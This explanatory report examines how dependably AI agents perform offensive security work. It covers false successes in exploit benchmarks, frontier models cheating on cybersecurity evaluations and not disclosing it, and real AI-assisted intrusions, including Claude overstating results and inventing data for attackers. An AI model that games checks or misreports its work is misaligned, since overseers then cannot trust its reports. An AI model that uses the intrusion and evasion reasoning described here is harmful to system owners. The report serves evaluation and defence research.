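Suppose a school's calendar program is known to leave out the birthdays of pupils born on 29 February in years without that date. The school asks a language model for a small program that demonstrates the mistake and prints "mistake confirmed" if it succeeds. An automatic checker accepts any program that finishes and prints those words.

The model's program could pass without demonstrating the mistake. It might print the required words on its last line whatever happened before. It might contain its own small calendar with the same mistake written in, and never start the school's program. It might enter a birthday on 31 February and crash the calendar, which is a real mistake but not the one the school asked about. Or it might delete the birthday with the ordinary delete button, then find it missing and print the words.

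All of these programs print the same words as a real demonstration. The school could find the real one by repairing the mistake and running every program again. Only a real demonstration would stop printing the words, because it depends on the mistake. CyberGym compares the faulty and repaired versions of a program for the same reason.

The message is evidence of the mistake only if it would not appear without the mistake. Checking this requires a repaired copy or some other independent knowledge of the right answer, which researchers call ground truth.

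### Twenty flaws in Java programs

*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real attempts go wrong in this way. Its system, PoC-Gym, gives a model the source code of a Java program and a description of a known flaw in it, then prompts it to write a proof of concept. If the result fails the system's automatic checks, the model gets feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used 20 flaws in programs of about 1,600 to 237,000 lines, and tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

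Of 338 runs, 116 (34%) passed PoC-Gym's own checks. The researchers then reran those 116 programs, recorded which lines of code each one executed, and compared the record with the known location of the flaw. Only 65 (19% of all runs) had reached the vulnerable code, so the other 51 (44% of the apparent successes) had passed without ever running it. The automatic checks counted 19 of the 20 flaws as reproduced at least once, but the recordings support only 12.

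The strictness of the checks made a large difference. In some runs, a program passed if it finished and gave a sign of success, such as a printed message backed by a new file. In others, the model also received a trace, a suggested path through the code from where outside data enters to where it could do harm. To pass, its program had to reach the end of that path. The table shows how many of the 20 flaws each model appeared to reproduce, and for how many it actually reached the vulnerable code.

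| Model | Passed, without a trace | Reached the flaw | Passed, with a trace | Reached the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Without a trace, gpt-oss-20b passed most often but reached the flaw least often, so ranking the models by the automatic checks would have put the weakest one first. Adding the trace cut the total number of passes from 52 to 31, but the number that reached the flaw fell only from 22 to 21. The stricter check therefore mostly removed false successes. The comparison is imperfect because the trace also gave the models a hint, and each model had up to five runs per flaw with a trace but only one without.

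Gezgin and colleagues examined the false successes by hand and found the same mistakes as in the calendar example. One program contained its own version of a routine for unpacking archives, including the flaw, and never called the real one. Another checked for the expected effect, didn't find it, and reported success anyway. A third produced the expected file through an ordinary, permitted use of the software. These false successes occurred even though the instructions had clearly told the models not to report success without checking.

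Some errors began before the model wrote any code. PoC-Gym uses a language model to prepare guidance on each flaw and to choose the traces. When the guidance described only a general type of flaw, or the trace led to an unrelated part of the program, the model could follow the guidance or trace and still miss the intended flaw.

A weak check may also cause a model to stop too soon. In runs without a trace, Claude Sonnet 4's false successes took a median of three rounds and its genuine ones took six. This difference could be chance, since it comes from only 17 runs, but a check that passes a poor attempt gives the model no signal that a better one is needed.

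Even 65 is a generous count of exploits, because the final check tests only whether a program executed code in the vulnerable part of the software, which a harmless request could also do. Of the four outcomes described at the start, reaching the code comes before triggering the flaw and well before gaining any access. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

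### Filtering out the false successes

The main reply to these results is that better checking can remove most false successes. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between several agents. One agent checks a report of a suspected bug for errors. Another tries to write a program that triggers the bug, and saves a record of what happened. A third reruns the program in a fresh copy of the environment, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and bases its verdict only on what it observes.

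In one case, the first agent rejected a report that a program copied zero bytes of memory in a forbidden way. The agent compared two versions of the programming language's documentation and found that the rule had changed to allow the copy. In another case, the third agent rejected a supposed demonstration after running it under several settings and never seeing the expected error.

The researchers tested AnyPoC on 192 reports about seven large programs, including the Firefox and Chromium browsers. Only half of the reports described real bugs. For comparison, they gave the same reports directly to the two coding agents that AnyPoC ran on, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex. People then judged every proof of concept.

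| System | Real bugs: valid proof | Real bugs: invalid proof | Real bugs: rejected | False reports: invalid proof | False reports: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 92 | 4 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 14 | 82 |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 82 | 14 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 4 | 92 |

About half of the ordinary agents' proofs for real bugs were invalid, and the agents nearly always produced a "proof" even when the bug wasn't real. AnyPoC reduced the total number of invalid proofs from 143 to 20 with Claude Code, and from 122 to 6 with Codex. Invalid proofs include those that relied on unrealistic settings or on internal parts of a program that no user could reach, even if they triggered the bug.

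Most of the correct rejections of false reports came early. On average, the agent that reads the reports made 72% of them, the agent that writes the proofs made 21% by giving up, and the final check made 7.5%. Zhao and colleagues don't give this breakdown for invalid proofs of real bugs, where the final check may have mattered more.

AnyPoC cost about twice as much per report as the ordinary agents ($5.02 compared with $2.42 for Claude Code), and its filtering rejected 28 of the 96 real bugs with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. Two runs of Claude Code, which together cost about as much as AnyPoC, produced valid proofs for 56 real bugs, compared with AnyPoC's 62, and left 366 proofs for people to check instead of 82.

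The choice of reports favoured AnyPoC to some extent, because half of the false reports were written by an AI agent and had already been rejected by AnyPoC. But people had written the other 48, and AnyPoC still rejected 40 of those when used with Claude Code and 47 when used with Codex, so the filtering result doesn't depend on the reports it had already rejected. The improvement in valid proofs is less certain, because for real bugs that people had reported, AnyPoC with Codex produced 26 valid proofs and Codex alone produced 24.

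The equal mix of real and false reports also makes the remaining errors look less important than they would be in practice. By February 2026, the researchers' bug-finding agent had written 1,214 reports on these programs, and they counted 48 as real bugs, or about 4%. The share of proofs that are valid depends on this mix:

share valid = pv / (p(v + i) + (1 − p)f)

The share of proofs that are valid depends on how many of the reports describe real bugs. With Codex, AnyPoC produced valid proofs for 61 of 96 real bugs and invalid proofs for 2. It also produced invalid proofs for 4 of 96 false reports. At those rates, if 4% of reports described real bugs, about 38% of AnyPoC's proofs would be valid. The figure would be 15% for AnyPoC with Claude Code and about 2% for either ordinary agent.

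Filtering therefore makes the results far more useful, but when real bugs are rare, most of the proofs that pass could still be wrong. The true share of real bugs may be somewhat higher than 4%, because the researchers also discarded duplicates.

When the researchers used AnyPoC to look for new bugs, three people made the final decision on about 2,700 reports and ended up with 121 new bugs. The developers of the affected programs confirmed 108 of these and had fixed 92, which is better evidence that the bugs are real than any automatic check. Many of the bugs were ordinary programming mistakes that an attacker couldn't use.

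### When an agent gets round the test

A hidden secret is a stronger check than a printed message because an agent can't invent it. Capture-the-flag tasks use this method, but an agent can sometimes obtain the secret, or a published solution, without doing what the task was meant to measure.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it had examined for this behaviour sometimes attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. AISI hadn't prompted any of them to cheat. It counts an action as cheating if the action breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of a task to take a shortcut. The label doesn't necessarily mean the model intended to deceive anyone.

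Each model made 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the share in which each model attempted to cheat:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
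| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gaps among the three OpenAI models could be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. Even if every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had led to an undeserved pass, its score would have risen by at most 14 percentage points. AISI also has people review the records behind its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in them. But it calls the figures lower bounds, because the language model it used to detect attempts may have missed some.

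Asking the model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. Models didn't consistently disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often gave no warning either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to write any. A beginner who relies on an agent's own account of an attack would have the same problem, and would lack AISI's monitoring tools and staff.

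Some of this behaviour would still count as success for an attacker, who doesn't have to follow the test's rules. Looking up the answer to a test doesn't show that an agent can carry out an attack, but OpenAI's models carried out a real one when they broke into a system at Hugging Face that was outside the test.

### How much cheating can change a measurement

A moderate amount of cheating can affect some measurements much more than it affects a simple pass rate. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks. Scoring these tasks raises the same problem as scoring attacks.

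METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

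| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model behaved the same way in each case. One reason is that METR has few very long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test includes over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. An estimate of 270 hours therefore extrapolates far beyond the longest task, and changing a few results on the long tasks can change it a lot.

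None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the run out avoids both errors, but it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

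METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

A published success rate for attack tasks is also hard to interpret unless it comes with the number of runs that broke the rules and an explanation of how the testers counted them. Such runs probably distort AISI's pass rates less than METR's horizon, because a pass rate doesn't require extrapolation.

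### Checking a success on a live system

All of these checks depend on knowledge or resources that the researchers had in advance and that an attacker in an unfamiliar cloud account usually lacks. Gezgin and colleagues knew where each flaw was. Zhao and colleagues had the source code, working copies they could run repeatedly, and people to judge the results. AISI had planted the secrets and kept full records of each run.

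Open-source software is a partial exception, because anyone can run a private copy and test whether it has the flaw. But the target may have a different version, different settings or an extra safeguard. AISI's source-code review of its own research platform produced false alarms for reasons like these.

Many cloud weaknesses are permissions broader than the owner intended, so there is no faulty line of code to trace. When an agent reads a file in someone else's storage, the request may look normal whether the file is confidential and was exposed by accident or is a brochure the owner published on purpose. Whether the access was unauthorised depends on what the owner intended, which an outsider may only be able to guess.

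The four outcomes also differ in how easily an outsider can recognise them. An attacker trying to trigger a flaw inside a remote service often sees only a reply, and an error message could mean that the flaw was triggered, that a defence blocked the request or that the service was down. A copy of the customer records is much better evidence because someone can inspect it. Even then, an agent might mistake sample data for real customer records, or report already public records as a valuable find.

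False successes are therefore likely to be most common in the early and middle stages of an attack and rarer once the attacker has the data. But an agent bases its later steps on these early errors. For example, an agent that treats an invalid password as a working one may keep trying to use it until the run ends. A later section describes a real campaign in which a model overstated its results to its operators.

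The account's owner can check a reported success much more easily than an attacker can, by reading the permission rules, looking up each request in the logs, and asking the engineers what they meant to allow. The same agent may therefore be more dependable for a defender testing the company's own systems than for an attacker, even if it makes the same mistakes for both.

In Forescout's test of the OpenNDS software, the researchers could recognise the models' many false reports because they already knew the software well.

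None of these studies measured how often agents report false successes in a live cloud account. PoC-Gym's figure of 44% comes from older models and known flaws in Java programs, so it can't be used as an estimate of that rate. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but they have less information for detecting them in an unfamiliar account.

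## How consistently attacks succeed and what a failed attempt costs

An agent that breaks into a target once may fail on its next ten tries. How much this matters depends on the job. Someone who can keep trying without consequences needs only one success, but malware that runs once on each victim's machine has to work nearly every time.

### Three ways to count repeated runs

The simplest measure is the success rate of a single run, p. Suppose a system makes k runs at the same task and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Two more measures then follow from p:

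- chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- chance of success in all k runs = pᵏ

The table shows both for ten runs.

| Success rate of one run | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | About 6 in a billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The top row uses the rate at which GPT-4's scripts passed Netskope's test on the cloud desktop (3 of 20).

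Researchers often write "at least one success in k attempts" as pass@k and "success in all k attempts" as pass^k. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, takes pass@k from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues and pass^k from a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. The labels aren't always used consistently. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses "Pass@3 (Avg.)" for the average success rate of a single run and "Pass@3 (Max)" for at least one success in three runs.

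Long attacks are fragile for the same reason as the exploit with twenty details described earlier. If an attack has six necessary steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack works 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). For the whole attack to work 90% of the time, each step must work about 98% of the time.

Whether an attack succeeds every time is hard to measure because it takes many runs. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) cites a survey that found earlier studies typically made between one and ten runs per model. By the Wilson method, even ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%, though a system with that rate would succeed ten times in a row only about 4% of the time.

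### When every run fails for the same reason

The same average success rate can lead to different results when an agent retries. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs across a group of cloud accounts. If each run has an independent 50% chance of success in every account, the agent can expect to get into about 99.9% of them with ten tries at each. But if a permission rule blocks every version of the code in half the accounts, and the code always works in the rest, the agent will get into only 50%, however many times it tries.

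Most real results fall between these extremes. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks that the agents had to work through from a single entry point. Their figures in the table are for GPT-5.5 with Codex, the strongest system they tested.

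| Test | Success rate of one run | At least one success, if runs were independent | At least one success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Patch-to-PoC*, two runs | 56% and 52% | 79% | 63% |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications, three runs | 16% | 41% | 28% |
| Liu and colleagues, company networks, three runs | 32% | 68% | 44% |

In all three rows, repeated attempts helped less than the formula predicts. *Patch-to-PoC* also describes further attempts at the 37 flaws that the agent had twice failed to reproduce. The agent reproduced one more on the third attempt and none after that. If those 37 flaws had been no harder than the others, it would have reproduced about 20 on the third attempt alone.

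For the web applications, at least part of the shared cause of failure is the flaw's distance from the starting page. The success rate fell from 35% for flaws two interactions away to 11% for flaws six interactions away. A run that stays near the starting page misses the deeper flaws, and later runs also miss them if they behave the same way.

The same unevenness makes agents more consistent on the tasks they can do. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a 2026 benchmark of 507 business tasks, gave each model 20 attempts at every task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of its runs and completed 47% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about one task in 50,000 on all 20 attempts. Kimi K3 was less consistent. It completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time, so a single success would be much weaker evidence that it could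 repeat the task.

Sometimes every attempt at a task fails because of the model rather than the task. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four tries at each of 250 security repairs. GPT-6 Astra failed all four tries at 33 repairs that Claude Opus 5.5 completed at least once, and Opus 5.5 failed all four at 17 that Astra completed at least once. Retries also helped Opus 5.5, the less consistent model, more than Astra. Opus 5.5 had both successful and failed tries on 66 tasks, compared with 44 for Astra.

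Many tasks give different results from one run to the next. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which one model had mixed results on 45 of 79 capture-the-flag tasks and another had mixed results on 39. A single run of either model could therefore have been misleading on about half the tasks.

### Four hundred runs at one target

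Erdem ran four older or smaller models 100 times each against a rented Microsoft Azure cloud machine with three deliberately weak services. A run counted as a full success if the agent broke into all three.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Few failures of any kind |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | An outage at Anthropic (39 runs) |
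| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of turns (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the job finished too early (52 runs) |

Claude's average success rate of 61% is misleading because the outage caused all 39 of its failures. The other 61 runs were all full successes, so by the Wilson method, the true rate while the service was working was probably at least 94%. An immediate retry during the outage would probably have failed too. Erdem at first mistook the outage failures for refusals and corrected the error after checking the full logs.

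These rates don't predict success against an ordinary cloud account. The weaknesses were simple, the instructions listed the stages of the attack, and the software around the models moved them on when they got stuck. Although the target was in a cloud, the weaknesses were in the three services rather than in the account's permission rules. The comparison between models is also imperfect because Claude accidentally ran with a higher randomness setting than the others.

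### Ten challenges, directed and broad

Wiz and Irregular tested how much agents depend on being given a specific target. Irregular published the study as *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, and Wiz as *AI Agents vs Humans*. In mid to late 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten practice websites modelled on real security incidents. Two of the websites involved weaknesses specific to AWS. An experienced human tester had already solved all ten.

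In the directed version, each agent worked on one website and had to find a hidden flag. All three models solved the same nine of the ten challenges, as the headline of SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* says. But on three of the nine, including one of the two AWS challenges, the agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs.

Irregular argues that these three should still count as solved, because four or five runs, at about $2 each, would probably reveal the flag. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 83% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one. But the companies don't publish the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or check whether the runs were independent.

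Some of the variation arose because, in one challenge, the agents guessed folder names from lists they had written themselves, and a run failed if its list lacked the right name. Repeating the challenge helped because the agents wrote a new list each time. The solution to the unsolved challenge depended on login details exposed in public code repositories. The agents attacked the website directly instead of looking there, so more runs of the same agents would probably have failed too.

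In the broad version, the agents received only the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to choose their own targets. They no longer solved all nine, and each flag they found cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Irregular attributes this to agents jumping between websites without following promising leads far enough. Each flag still cost only $1 to $10, which wouldn't deter an attacker willing to accept any flag. The missed flags are a bigger problem for an attacker who wants a particular one.

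Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with a newer model. GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications rose from 16% to 33% when the researchers told it which pages had flaws and what kind. On company networks, its success rate rose from 32% to 46% when they described the network's layout and weaknesses.

Wiz and Irregular also tried an agent on a real incident. Wiz's monitoring product had flagged an unusual request from a customer's rented machine, and the agent had to find out how the attacker had got in. It started with a few web directories from an earlier search (three according to Irregular, about five according to Wiz). It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, stayed within those directories and found nothing. A person who searched more widely found an exposed administration page in about five minutes.

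This is only one case, and the person had the advantage of watching the agent fail first. Still, it shows why the number of attempts can be a poor measure of effort, since all 500 calls depended on the same mistaken assumption about where to look.

### The right plan, badly carried out

Other failures happen after an agent has found the right weakness. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, August 2026) describes research by Tarun Koyalwar of the security company ProjectDiscovery, presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference. The research found that models often identified the correct attack and then made small mistakes carrying it out. Koyalwar gives figures in his own account, *Watching Agents Work*.

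Koyalwar gave several models 54 practice websites to attack, with no source code or hints, then read 54 failures by hand. The agent had attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish in 46 of them, and had failed to find the flaw in only one. The 54 failures are probably a selection, because three of the models he describes would have failed 59 times between them if every model attempted every website.

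Some of the mistakes were small. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it encoded one character incorrectly. Another read the right machine name in a file but then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine. A third named the flaw and the right technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time.

Koyalwar's result seems to conflict with the study by Wiz and Irregular, where agents sometimes looked in the wrong place, but the two studies used different targets and models. Each of Koyalwar's agents also had a single website to attack, so his result fits a directed task, where the agent doesn't have to find the target.

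It is less clear whether more runs would fix these mistakes. A new run might avoid an encoding slip, but a model that can't keep track of machine names will probably repeat its error. Koyalwar can't yet say how many failures came from a lack of ability and how many from a poor run. His two ways of measuring this give results that differ by a factor of about five.

### What a failed attempt costs

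In a benchmark, a failed run costs a few dollars. Irregular measures cost per success because it focuses on attackers who can try many systems and "retry without consequence". It also thinks four or five repeats are unlikely to raise alarms, but reports no test of this.

In a monitored cloud account, failures can leave evidence. If the owner has an assumed 5% chance of noticing each failure, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Mamun and colleagues' agents left traces that standard monitoring tools could record, but the team leaves measuring the chance of detection to later work.

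The 40% figure doesn't take into account that the attack may succeed before the tenth failure. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until either a run succeeds or the owner notices a failure and shuts the attacker out. If d is the chance that the owner notices a failure, then:

chance that success comes first = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success rate of one attempt | Owner notices 5% of failures | Owner notices 50% of failures |
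|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 15% | 78% | 26% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

Weak monitoring protects well only against attacks that rarely work. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the attacker usually succeeds before being noticed when the owner notices only 5% of failures, but is usually noticed first when the owner notices half.

The calculation depends heavily on whether a failure means a failed run or a failed request, because one failed run may contain many failed requests. If a run contains 20 failed requests, each with a 5% chance of detection, the owner would notice the run 64% of the time. The chance of detection may also rise as failures accumulate, because some defences respond to repetition. Liu and colleagues included simulated defenders that reacted to repeated failed logins, and report that agents repeatedly triggered decoy services and left warnings in the logs.

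Successful steps can raise alarms too. In the incident that Wiz and Irregular investigated, the alert came after the attacker had obtained login details and started using them. The formula leaves out this possibility, so it can overstate the attacker's chances.

### What happens when a defender responds

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 against an active AI defender, which used either the same model or a smaller one called alias2-mini. The defender had administrator access, full knowledge of the network and a 30-minute head start.

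| Simulated network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 11 machines taken in 4 h 11 min | 6 taken in 12 h 9 min | 11 taken in 4 h 45 min |
| Two linked organisations | 16 taken in about 48 hours, over several sessions | None | None |

On the network of two organisations, Opus 4.6 as defender found 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and contained the attack 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for about six more hours without taking over a machine. It lost its access because of an attempt that would have carried no penalty in an ordinary benchmark.

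Alarms only partly explain this result. The smaller defender put many of its protections in the wrong places, but the attacker still took nothing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place.

On the company network, both models detected the attack but failed to stop it. Opus 4.6 detected thousands of failed logins and blocked the attacker's address, but it left factory passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker eventually took control of the network. The smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it later locked itself out and saved no machines.

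These results show that how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back depends on the defender's response as well as on the alarm. Each combination of network and defender had only one run, so the results can't show how often a defender would win.

### When each argument holds

The argument that failed attempts do an attacker little harm is strongest when the attacker has many interchangeable targets. With a 1% chance of getting into each of 1,000 accounts, the attacker would get into ten on average, and a failure against one owner would rarely warn the others. The attacker must also be able to tell easily which attempts succeeded, and agents' false reports make that harder.

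Attacks on many targets can all fail for the same reason. If code depends on a default setting that the provider has since changed, it may fail in every account it targets. An average of ten successes across 1,000 accounts could therefore come from a 1% chance of getting into all of them and a 99% chance of getting into none.

A failed attempt sets an attacker back more when they want one particular account and its owner both watches for failures and acts on them, so the first few attempts matter most. On The Last Ones, the older version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 in 10 attempts and the newer version in 6 in 10. At those rates, an attacker would fail an average of 2.3 times before the first success with the older version and 0.7 times with the newer one. On a range without defenders, the extra failures take only time and money, but in a monitored account each one gives the owner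 another chance to respond.

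## What attacks outside the laboratory show

Of the published reports of real attacks, one from Sysdig, a cloud security company, is the most relevant to cloud accounts. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes how an attacker who was probably using a language model broke into an AWS account on 28 November 2025. Many of the attacker's requests failed, and some of the code referred to things that don't exist, but the attacker still gained administrative control in eight minutes.

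### Eight minutes in an AWS account

The attacker started with a valid login that someone had left in publicly readable storage. It belonged to an identity that the owner had probably created to automate routine AI jobs. That identity and some of the software in the account had more permissions than they needed, so the attacker only had to work out what those permissions allowed and didn't have to exploit a software flaw.

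Several attempts went wrong:

| What the attacker tried | What went wrong | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a user with "admin" in its name | The user had no administrator's rights | A later version of the code reached a user that did |
| Entering other AWS accounts | Three of the account numbers lay outside the victim's organisation | Those requests failed |
| Entering the organisation's main account | The identity that the attacker asked for doesn't exist in a main account | The request failed |
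| Starting a very large rented machine | AWS had no spare capacity, five times in a row | A smaller machine started, and the attacker shut it down after five minutes |
| Preparing a machine to train an AI model | The script named a code repository that doesn't exist | The training program would have been missing |

Most of these failures are common in code written for an unfamiliar environment. One of the three account numbers was AWS's placeholder, 123456789012, and another was the same digits in reverse. The third may belong to a real customer with no connection to the victim.

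Brucato and Clark inferred from these errors and other signs that the attacker used a language model. The code had detailed comments and thorough error handling, the attacker wrote it very quickly, and one session was named "claude-session". These signs aren't conclusive, since a person can copy a placeholder from a manual or type any session name. Taken together, they suggest the attacker probably used a model, but Brucato and Clark report no record of requests to one. The evidence also doesn't show whether a person or an agent decided what to try next.

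The attack succeeded because of the retries, regardless of who decided to make them. The first version of the code targeted the wrong user, and malware that had only one attempt would have failed at that point. The attacker replaced the code twice more, and the last version worked.

The attack succeeded despite unreliable code because the target was poorly protected and none of the code's failures ended the attempt. The owner could have prevented the intrusion by keeping the login private or granting fewer permissions. A response cut off the attacker's access after an hour and 51 minutes, before the attacker had finished setting up one planned way back into the account. To prevent the takeover, someone would have had to react within eight minutes.

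### Where retries stopped helping

In a larger campaign, the same approach failed against better defences. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, one person or a very small group, with low to medium technical skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control the traffic entering a company's network. The firewalls were in more than 55 countries, and the campaign did not involve AWS's own cloud.

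The attacker got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet and protected with weak passwords. The models helped the attacker try this simple method on many firewalls and then explore the networks behind them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

The attacker had also left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server, so AWS could read about the failures as well as the successes. The notes record repeated failures at anything beyond the simplest attacks. Some owners had already fixed the flaw, some had closed the necessary network connection, and some ran a version without the flaw. The attacker's final assessment of one victim described its most important systems as "well-protected".

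AWS found that the models produced technically accurate instructions, but that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan and couldn't repair failed exploits. One generated tool did its main job but broke in unusual cases. These failures fit the argument that people who can't repair generated code gain little from it, but the attacker still got into more than 600 firewalls by abandoning difficult targets for easier ones. AWS doesn't report how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown.

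### Agents that handled their own failures

Sysdig has since reported attacks in which it thinks an agent did the retrying. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that began with a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The attacker then moved through a cloud account to an internal database and copied its contents. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline spans about 69 minutes. The last stage took less than two minutes.

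Clark attributes that stage to an agent, partly because the commands formatted their output for a program to read, and partly because one contained a note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do". He also argues that the agent guessed the database's layout. The agent requested six tables by name, although nothing on the machine identified the application that used the database. Five of the names resembled table names in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and the sixth appears in no published version of Langflow.

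A simpler explanation is that the agent used feedback from the database instead of guessing the table names. According to the timeline, it requested a list of tables eight seconds before it requested the first one, so it may just have read the names. Either way, it coped with a database that it had apparently never seen before.

Clark doesn't say whose systems these were. Security companies often set up decoys to study attackers, and a decoy may be easier to break into than a company's real systems.

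In July 2026, Sysdig reported a ransomware attack, in which an attacker encrypts a victim's data and demands payment. Paganini (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, relays Sysdig's assessment that a language model ran the whole operation. The agent broke into a server, moved to a separate live system, encrypted a database there and destroyed data. Security Magazine reports that it repeated failed attempts with new settings and once turned a failed login into a working one in 31 seconds. Few human defenders could respond that quickly.

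Expel, another security company, is more sceptical in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). It points out that a person was behind the agent and that the usual defences still apply. The attack also began with a flaw that had been in the public catalogue of software flaws since 2025. So in both of Sysdig's agent cases, as in the November intrusion, the owner had left an easy way in.

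### Campaigns seen from the model's side

Sysdig had to infer that a model was involved, but an AI company can see what people ask its model to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

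Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to a break-in. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

The estimate describes how the group divided the work and doesn't measure how much of it succeeded. If "a handful" means five, the attacks succeeded against about one target in six. Many of the other targets may have had no weakness that Claude could use, and Anthropic may have stopped some attempts early by detecting the campaign.

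Claude also frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Humans did only a small share of the work, but without their checks the group could not have told real results from false ones.

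Anthropic thinks other leading models probably behave in similar ways, but it sees only how people use Claude and gives no evidence about other models.

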